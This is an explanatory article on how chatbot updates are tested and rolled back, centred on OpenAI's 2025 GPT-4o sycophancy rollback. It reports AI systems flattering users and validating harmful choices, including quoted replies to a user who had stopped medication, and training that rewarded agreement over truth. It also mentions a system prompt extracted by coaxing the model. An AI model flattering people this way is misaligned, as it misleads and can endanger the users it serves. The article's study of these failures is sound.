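# AI releases withdrawn after testing failures: the 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and similar cases

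## How is a chatbot update tested before release?

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used every week. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and three days later OpenAI began moving users back to the previous version. Two other developers, xAI with its chatbot Grok and Anthropic with its chatbot Claude, have also had to undo faulty updates. Developers normally test an update before release, so each case raises the question of what the tests missed, or whether anyone ran them.

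Researchers call the fault in GPT-4o sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. For example, a user with no savings and no customers might say they will quit their job tomorrow to sell candles. A sycophantic model would call the plan courageous and offer to draft the resignation letter, when a useful answer would ask how the user plans to pay the rent. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed within days and added that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

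### What can change under the same name

A chatbot is a language model plus ordinary software, and a developer can update either one without changing the name users see.

The deepest change an update can make is to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a given text. A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, which OpenAI describes as a two-step process. In the first step, the model trains on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the training system rates them and adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for things such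 as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The model's final behavior depends partly on how much each signal counts.

Each round of post-training produces new weights. OpenAI shipped five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o within a year of its launch in May 2024, all under the same name. The company often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into a single candidate, which can have faults that none of the adjustments had on their own.

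The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's first message, is much easier to change because editing it requires no training. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the prompt in the Claude apps supplies current information and encourages certain behaviors, such as discussing topics factually, and the company revises it from time to time. Those revisions do not affect software that outside programmers connect to the model, so two people using the same Claude model on the same day can get different behavior. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through a "Personality System Prompt Update", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

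Changing a default setting can also change how a chatbot behaves. Many current models reason through a problem in text before they answer, and a setting controls how much they reason. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium in Claude Code, its programming tool, because long waits were making the screen appear frozen. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and the company reversed the change a month later. When OpenAI shortened two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings in January 2026, it also accidentally lowered a third, meant for extended reasoning, and did not restore it until February 4.

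Finally, the surrounding code selects how much of the earlier conversation, which stored memories about the user and which search results the model reads. It may also pick the model that answers. Since 2025, ChatGPT has routed messages showing acute distress to particular models. A fault in this code can look exactly like a fault in the model. Anthropic wrote code to discard Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the code discard reasoning at every later turn as well, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive although its weights had not changed. At xAI in July 2025, a code update gave Grok outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

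### The checks before release

In May 2025, OpenAI described the checks that a candidate model went through at the time. Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, regards these checks as standard industry practice and estimates that they yield hundreds of separate signals about a model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar procedure for Claude, with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers, and release to a small group first.

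OpenAI first lists offline evaluations, which are automated tests run on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees the model. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be to people. Because the prompts are fixed, the developer can test the old and new versions on them and look for regressions, or ways the new version is worse. These tests catch a fault only if someone anticipated it and wrote prompts that reveal it. OpenAI did not say that these scores alone could stop a launch.

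In expert testing, staff spend a good deal of time talking to each candidate, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". The testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. They judge whether the answers feel helpful and respectful, and try to notice problems that the automated tests and user trials miss. Their opinions did not block a release in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update although some testers had said it felt slightly off.

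Safety evaluations were the only category that OpenAI called "blocking", meaning that a failure could by itself stop a release. The company judged the model against a safety bar it had set itself. Most of these tests concerned harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, but OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It measured hallucination (the confident statement of invented facts) and deception too, but used those results more to track progress than to block releases. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns as well.

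Some models get additional safety checks. If a model may be among the most capable available, OpenAI tests whether it could contribute to severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Such models also undergo red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company deliberately attack the model to find out what they can make it do. OpenAI can also use red teaming for risky new kinds of products. It counts both checks as safety evaluations and says it has always given weight to red teaming in the final decision, so it could presumably have stopped a launch over a serious finding. For big launches, the company publishes a report on the model's safety tests and risks, called a system card. An adjustment to the personality of a year-old model would not obviously require any of these steps.

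The last check is a small A/B test, which OpenAI runs once a candidate has been through the safety checks and looks like an improvement. Some users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI then compares aggregate data on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers people prefer when they see both, and how much they use the product. A bad result would be a reason to hold a model back, though OpenAI did not list these tests among the checks that can block a launch. A good result could help justify a launch, as it did in April 2025.

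OpenAI has since added a further check called Deployment Simulation. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, strips out identifying details, removes the old model's reply and has the candidate model write a new one. Because the prompts come from real use, testers don't have to guess what people will ask. OpenAI then searches the new replies for bad behavior and counts how often each kind occurs, to forecast its rate after release. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate turned out to be 10 in 100,000, for example, the forecast might have been 15, or a little under 7.

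These checks all apply to candidate models. A revised system prompt or a change in the surrounding code may go through a different process before release. Anthropic's faulty code for discarding old reasoning went through human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and a period of use by the company's own staff. Anthropic committed to running a broad set of model evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt only after the product's problems in spring 2026.

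### Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback

Testing can continue during the release. In a staged rollout, the developer gives the update to a growing share of users, so that faults can be found before they affect everyone. Engineers also speak of canarying. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in a handbook on running large online services, defines this as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it before deciding whether to continue. The changed part is the canary, and the rest serves as the control. If the canary does worse, the rollout stops. Canarying resembles an A/B test, but it is usually meant to detect faults rather than to find out which version people prefer.

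Each stage of a rollout has to last long enough for a fault to appear. OpenAI started rolling out its GPT-4o update on a Thursday and finished on Friday. It watched early usage and user feedback for the next two days, and the problem was clear by Sunday, but the update had already reached all users. Anthropic has said that it will add "soak periods" to any change that might make Claude less capable, on top of gradual rollouts. During a soak period, a developer waits and watches for problems before taking a change further.

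Monitoring continues after the rollout, and some of it is automatic. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI said it had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but its monitoring tools detected a rise in content flags.

In a rollback, the developer withdraws a version and returns users to an earlier one. Editing the system prompt is faster than replacing the model. With GPT-4o, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday night, which quickly reduced the sycophancy, and started the full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

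### Five ways for testing to fail

Developers sometimes release a faulty update because they rushed, but haste directly explains only one of at least five ways that testing can fail. The examples here are invented.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped or shortened | The developer has a test and cuts it short or does not run it | A company plans two weeks of red teaming and stops after three days to meet a launch date |
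| Missing | Nobody has built a test for the fault | A company checks a tutoring bot's algebra but not whether it simply does the pupil's homework |
| Insensitive | The test runs but is too weak to detect the fault | A set of single questions gives no hint of a fault that appears only in long conversations |
| Overruled | The test detects the fault and someone releases the update regardless | Testers report that a bot insults customers, and a manager ships it because its coding scores rose |
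| Bypassed | The change reaches users without going through the test | An engineer edits the live system prompt at night and tells no one |

More testing time fully fixes the problem of a shortened test. The company in the first example needs only eleven more days of red teaming.

When there is no test for a fault, extra time helps if someone uses it to build one, but they must first suspect the fault. Running a mathematics benchmark for another month will not reveal sycophancy. Open-ended testing partly solves this problem, because an expert who chats with a model for a week may notice something that nobody had thought to measure.

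Whether more testing improves an insensitive test depends on why the test is insensitive. If it has too few samples, adding more helps. OpenAI makes this case for Deployment Simulation, whose coverage grows as the company uses more computing power. However, the company does not expect the method, in its experiments so far, to measure behavior rarer than one message in 200,000, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a run of a million. If the test contains the wrong kind of question, adding more of the same kind does not help. Before a release in April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the length of answers. It tested the change for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran. Afterwards it ran a broader set, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop that the original set could not detect.

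When a developer overrules a test's warning, more time for testing doesn't help, because the developer already has the warning. The developer needs a rule about whose objection can stop a launch. More testing might even make matters worse by producing more favorable numbers to weigh against a single unfavorable judgment. Lambert thinks that trusting measurements over intuition is central to how researchers and engineers work. If a change bypasses testing altogether, the developer needs to control who can change the live system and how, because even a thorough test can't catch a change that never goes through it.

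Some failures fit more than one category. If a developer's general personality test misses flattery, one could say that the test was insensitive or that a test for flattery was missing. The more useful label depends on whether anyone had built a test for flattery. A single release can also involve several failures at once, such as a gap in the automated tests and a human warning that the decision-makers discounted. A bad release is therefore weak evidence on its own that anyone cut testing short. Showing that requires knowing which tests the developer ran, what the results were, and who decided to go ahead.

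## Why did OpenAI release the April 2025 GPT-4o update?

OpenAI released the update because users in an A/B test liked it, and the company gave their approval more weight than the unease of some of its expert testers. It also had no test for sycophancy that might have supported the testers. OpenAI gave this explanation a week after the launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times in November, gives a fuller account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI overruled the testers, but they say the testers had identified the fault much more plainly than OpenAI's explanation suggested.

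### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. In its release notes for April 25, the company said it had improved when the model saves memories and how well it solves problems in science and mathematics. It also said it had made "subtle changes" to the model's answers to make it more proactive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

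Altman was already hearing complaints about flattery. An X user had written that the model was "feeling very yes-man like lately", and on April 25 Altman agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). A day later, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that Altman admitted the updated model still "glazes too much", slang for praising excessively.

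Users spent the weekend posting examples. When one proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift, the model called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, reprinted from The Wall Street Journal, describes another user who asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. The model replied that "you might actually be closer to that than you realize". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) records a more worrying exchange. A user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and the model answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

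These screenshots prove that the model could answer this way, but they are weak evidence of how often it did, because people share the most absurd replies and some users were trying to provoke them. OpenAI had better evidence because it could see user feedback and internal data from the whole service. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model's behavior did not meet its expectations.

On April 27, Altman posted that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. The programmer Simon Willison obtained both versions of the prompt from someone who had coaxed the model into revealing them. His *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025) shows that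 the old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

On Monday, April 28, the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and the company began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would reach paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

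OpenAI's first statement, published on Tuesday, April 29, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not mention the expert testers or explain how the update had passed OpenAI's checks. Fortune, commenting while the company was still working on fixes, assumed that testing had missed the fault because emotional responses are so subjective. However, OpenAI's longer postmortem, published on Friday, May 2, revealed that some testers had sensed a problem. Willison, who had found the first statement thin, compared the postmortem to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

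### How training made the model flatter

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. According to OpenAI, these included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The company suspects that each change contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined.

One change in the update was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. However, users sometimes favor agreeable answers, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of what it calls its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

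An invented example shows how this can happen without any signal being faulty in itself. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is sound, and during training the model writes two answers. The honest answer points out the plan's weaknesses. It scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on how much users like it. The flattering answer scores 0.6 on the primary reward and 0.8 on user liking. Let *w* be the share of the total weight that goes to user liking, with the rest going to the primary reward. The combined scores are then:

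- honest answer: 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.4 × *w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering answer: 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.8 × *w* = 0.6 + 0.2*w*

The scores are equal when 0.2 = 0.6*w*, which makes *w* one third. Above that, the flattering answer wins.

| Weight on user liking | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honesty |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.64 | Honesty |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.66 | Honesty |
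| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.68 | Flattery |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Flattery |

The primary reward rates the honest answer higher in every row. It just counts for less further down the table.

Testing each change separately can mislead, as the same example illustrates. Suppose the weight on user liking starts at 0.2, and two teams each propose a change that raises it by 0.1. Either change alone brings the weight to 0.3, where the honest answer still scores higher, so both teams report that their change is harmless. Together they bring it to 0.4, and the flattering answer scores higher. Even a narrow lead can change a model's behavior if it recurs across many prompts.

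Real training is much messier than this. OpenAI has not published its signals or their weights, and fresher data would not appear as a weight. The company called its explanation an early assessment, but the reporters' sources gave a similar one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that teams reviewed the parts of the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

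It is less clear whether this use of feedback was new. In its first statement, OpenAI said it routinely uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models to apply its principles. In the postmortem, it said the April update had introduced a reward signal based on the same data. Willison took this to mean that the ratings had never influenced the model in this way before, which surprised him because OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI had used the ratings earlier in another part of training. Users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o before. According to To Vima, people involved in the model's training told The Wall Street Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices.

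OpenAI had seen cases where stored memories about a user made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

The system prompt briefly seemed to be the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote after Sunday's patch that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", and the instruction to match the user's vibe seemed to explain them. Willison first reported that instruction as the cause, then added a correction. OpenAI had confirmed that it was not the cause, and other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. The patch was a temporary workaround for a fault in the model's weights, so OpenAI still had to withdraw the model.

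### What each check found

By April 2025 OpenAI had a more elaborate process for choosing an update than its postmortem describes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers created many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. The company picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and gave them to some users in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

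OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, especially those that tested behavior. The A/B tests seemed to show that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI does not report that the update failed any safety evaluation.

The exception was expert testing, in which OpenAI says some testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. The New York Times reports that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran this check after HH had won the A/B tests. OpenAI does not give the order of the tests for this update, but it lists A/B tests last in describing its usual process.

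No test in the deployment process tracked sycophancy, so there was no score to settle the disagreement. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as models mirroring their users and users relying on models emotionally, but had not yet made them part of deployment. It was also working on sycophancy tests, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The gap is odd because OpenAI had already told its models not to flatter users. The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) dated two weeks before the launch has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", which says that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". According to the section, the facts a model gives should stay the same however the user phrases a question, and a user who asks for criticism should get constructive feedback. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that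 doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. The acceptable answer praises the poem and mentions the pattern, while the unacceptable answer only praises it.

OpenAI could easily have turned such examples into test questions. It could also have used or adapted sycophancy tests that outside researchers had published, and its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on measuring whether models follow their developers' written rules, cites the April update as a case where a model broke its developer's rules.

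### Why the users' verdict won

OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between launching an update that had good evaluations and A/B results and withholding it because of some testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a similar account, in which OpenAI favored performance metrics over testers' impressions.

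Several things favored the users' verdict over the testers'. Testers had no formal power to stop a launch over the model's personality, so those who objected to its tone had to persuade someone who did, and the available numbers all supported a launch. OpenAI acknowledged that its process for reviewing general behavior was less robust and less formal than its process for the safety risks it tracked.

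The rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had also become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update and had introduced usage tracking two years earlier, when some colleagues questioned why it mattered whether people used the product. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the newspaper that the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Anyone who held that view, which is reasonable for most software, would have seen HH's return rate as further evidence of quality. OpenAI's postmortem lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure but does not mention return visits as a reason for the launch, so the evidence that they influenced it comes from the employees' accounts.

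The stakes probably also seemed low. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not proactively announce it. The company says that personal advice was not a primary focus at the time, although people were using ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier. A slightly gushing tone matters more when people ask about their medication than when they want help writing code.

Another warning came in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the newspaper that this brought the new behavior to the company's attention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report whether the people who approved HH considered those emails. Altman's launch-day reply to the yes-man complaint suggests that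 he regarded flattery as a flaw to fix in a later update and saw no reason to hold this one back.

Neither account names the person who made the final decision. In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law listed the approval process and the person accountable for it among its open questions.

### How clearly did the testers name the problem?

OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its internal hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times that the Model Behavior team found HH too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

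It is hard to see how a team could open a Slack channel about sycophancy without flagging it, but both accounts could be literally true. The discussion may have taken place outside the formal test, so that nobody used the word in the testers' report. Some expert testers may have belonged to other teams and noticed only the tone. The reporters mention the channel before the release decision but don't date it, and staff may have opened it to discuss a tendency they had noticed in several versions.

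OpenAI's sentence is also ambiguous. It could mean that no tester reported sycophancy, or that nobody had asked the testers to look for it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adopts the second reading and says that OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style. The postmortem says only that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

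OpenAI was in the best position to know why it released the update, because it had the test reports, the internal messages and the people who made the decision. It wrote the postmortem within a week of the rollback, while memories were fresh. But it was explaining its own mistake to its customers, chose what to disclose, and published none of the reports or messages. It also had an incentive to describe the warning it ignored as vague, because ignoring a precise one would be more embarrassing.

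The reporters could compare many people's recollections, and they cite three of those people for their account of the Slack channel. Some interviewees spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. They were recalling events from about seven months earlier, and by then it was widely known that HH had been sycophantic. Staff who had felt in April that something was off could easily remember their objections as clearer than they were, and members of Model Behavior had an interest in showing that they had been right. The article does not quote any messages from the channel.

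Somebody at OpenAI had probably identified the excessive validation before the launch. Several employees told the newspaper about the team's concern, and the company concedes that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Altman publicly complained about the model's "glazing", or excessive flattery, on the day the rollout finished. It is less certain that anyone described the problem that way to the people who approved the release. Dated messages from the Slack channel could settle this, and Georgetown Law's questions for the company include what its internal messages show it knew before April 25.

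If OpenAI's account is complete, the decision-makers had a vague feeling to weigh against favorable statistics, and a sycophancy test would have given them new information. But if the employees are right, the decision-makers could have learned what was wrong with HH by asking the team that had tested it.

### A missing test and an overruled warning

In either version of events, OpenAI failed to include a sycophancy test in its deployment process and overruled the one check that gave a warning.

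OpenAI also says that its offline evaluations "weren't broad or deep enough" to catch sycophantic behavior, but it had no deployment test for sycophancy at all. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "hadn't run the right tests" and so did not know that the model's behavior went against the company's goals.

Adler also asks what such tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. A bad score would not necessarily have stopped the launch. OpenAI might have used a sycophancy score mainly to track its progress, as it then did with hallucination and deception. Testers could have compared the score with the A/B results, but somebody would still have had to decide which mattered more.

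The warning OpenAI overruled came from its vibe checks, which are meant to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests miss. The vibe checks caught such a problem in April, but OpenAI discounted them on the basis of those same evaluations and tests. Willison considered this the biggest mistake in the affair.

OpenAI does not blame shortened testing. It says it thought it had the right checks in place, namely A/B tests, offline evaluations and expert reviews, and it does not say that any were cut short or left out. Haste may still have played a part. OpenAI has not disclosed how many days the testers had, how many of them felt uneasy, or how long the A/B tests ran, and newspapers reported that same month that it had reduced its testing time. But its explanation does not depend on a lack of time, since testers felt uneasy early enough for the company to consider holding the model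 back.

OpenAI said in its first statement that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and a longer trial might have helped with that. Users who enjoyed the praise for a few days might have tired of it within a month, or noticed that the model praised everything. But if they had kept enjoying it, a longer trial would only have strengthened the argument for launching.

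### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI told users that they were back on an earlier version with "more balanced behavior". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was GG, released in late March, and it was sycophantic too. Altman's complaint on April 27 had been about the last couple of updates, so it covered GG as well as HH. The reporters write that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. To Vima also reports that the company returned to a March version and that the model remained sycophantic.

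The DeepLearning.AI article names a different version, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, from November 2024. This is probably a mistake. OpenAI's release notes list GPT-4o updates on January 29 and March 27, 2025, between the November version and the one it withdrew, and its postmortem says it went back to "the previous GPT‑4o version". The confusion may have come from how OpenAI labels models for outside developers. At release, the March version was available to them only under a general name for the latest ChatGPT model, and OpenAI said a version with a date in its name would follow.

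OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced. That could be accurate, since it would only need to be less flattering than the April update. But the rollback removed only the flattery that the update had added. People who had found ChatGPT too agreeable in early April had the same model again in May, and some of the harm that users and their families later attributed to GPT-4o involved versions other than the April update.

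In the A/B tests, users who were not trying a candidate presumably still had GG, the version then in use. If OpenAI compared HH with GG, a favorable result meant that users preferred HH to a model that already flattered them. It could not show whether they would have been better off with a model that did not flatter them.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI made some promises in its April 29 statement and many more in the postmortem. These promises correspond fairly closely to what had gone wrong.

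| Problem in April | Promised change |
|---|---|
| No deployment test tracked sycophancy | Add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, and test more widely whether models follow the Model Spec |
| Testers' doubts could not stop a launch | Approve the model's behavior explicitly before each launch, treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns, and give hands-on testing more weight |
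| Offline evaluations and A/B tests looked good for a faulty model | Improve both, and be critical of metrics that conflict with hands-on testing |
| Few users could comment before the update reached everyone | In some cases, add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and report back before launch |
| Training gave too much weight to short-term feedback | Collect and use feedback in a way that favors long-term satisfaction, and steer training and system prompts away from sycophancy |
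| Users had little notice of what had changed | Announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations |
| One default personality had to suit 500 million people | Let users choose among several personalities and adjust the model's behavior as they talk to it |

OpenAI also said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

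OpenAI's promise most relevant to the April decision was to block a launch on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. A proxy measurement is an indirect one, such as counting compliments to roughly gauge sycophancy. If OpenAI had followed this rule in April, the good A/B results would not have been enough to justify launching HH despite the testers' doubts.

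The rule still leaves a lot to judgment, because OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, how strongly, or who decides whether an objection is serious enough. If every remark that a model felt slightly off could stop a release, OpenAI might never release anything, because people disagree about personality. According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, then the head of Model Behavior, said in a public Q&A on Reddit shortly after the rollback that some users had liked the recent model's outgoing, emoji-rich personality while others had found it off-putting. A tester who dislikes emojis and one who has noticed that the model endorses bad decisions might both report that its tone is off.

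Jang said OpenAI was building new ways to measure sycophancy more objectively and in more detail. Counting compliments would not be enough, because some are deserved. The tests would have to distinguish support from uncritical agreement, so that a model could encourage someone with a good business plan and still tell someone else that theirs would lose money.

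## Why can tests and user trials approve a worse model?

In OpenAI's A/B tests, users preferred HH's answers, probably partly because of the flattery that later led the company to withdraw the update. An A/B test measures people's reactions, and people can react well to something that is bad for them. A trial can also end before any harm appears, or include too few of the people the update would harm. Automated tests don't depend on users' reactions, but their scores vary by chance, so a small regression can look like no change or even an improvement.

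### Users can prefer the fault

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people prefer flattering answers, using a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers. GPT-4 labeled 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or agreed more with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from the labels, and it predicted 71.3% correctly on pairs held back for testing. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but any single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6%.

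For each of 266 common misconceptions, the same team wrote one answer that briefly corrected the user, one that also explained the correction, and one that persuasively agreed with the user. They scored the answers with a preference model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. Anthropic had used this model to train Claude 2. It rated the sycophantic answer above the brief correction 95% of the time, and above the full explanation for almost half of the hardest misconceptions. Human judges usually chose the explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot.

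Those judges did not hold the misconceptions, so they had no personal reason to want agreement. ChatGPT's users, however, rate answers to their own questions. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested people's reactions to advice about their own behavior. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's actions. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had made one version sycophantic, and it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models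 did.

| What the researchers measured | Change with sycophantic replies |
|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | 9% to 15% higher |
| Trust in the model | 6% to 9% higher |
| Intention to use it again | 13% higher |
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% to 62% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or repair the relationship | 10% to 28% lower |

A developer running an A/B test would see results like those in the first three rows but not the last two, and would conclude that the sycophantic model was better.

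Two of the three experiments appeared in a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. In the one added for the journal, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Participants rated advice more highly when they thought it came from a person, but sycophancy swayed their judgment just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

These results probably overstate the gap that a trial of two chatbot versions would find. The researchers compared endorsing replies with disapproving ones and included no neutral reply, so some of the gap may come from people disliking criticism. They also asked whether participants would return but did not observe whether they did.

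*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar live trial at Meta. Meta trained three versions of a Llama model, giving a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 to a signal based on the heart emojis that people attach to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. It then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. Compared with the first version, hearts rose by 9.7% in the second and 28% in the third, but the average score from Meta's helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%. If Meta had chosen by hearts alone, it would have picked the version with the lowest helpfulness score. The third version had also begun to end conversations for no reason, because people often give a heart to a friendly goodbye.

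Training a model to sound friendly can cause similar damage even without user votes. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained five models on them. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. When the researchers trained three of the models to sound cold, accuracy mostly stayed about the same or improved. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed after the warmth training, except in the smallest model, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

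There is also good evidence that people's taste for agreement is limited. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three datasets. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a public website where people compare models), and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right.

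However, Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to a trial on ChatGPT, because its users judge answers to their own prompts. The gap there was 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In Community Alignment, where researchers recruited people from five countries to study differences in values, the gap was slightly negative.

Users' preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models, using three tests. Training on people's preferences increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the models had trained on example answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why the effect can vary. Preference training increases sycophancy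 when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers, which depends on both the model and the reward.

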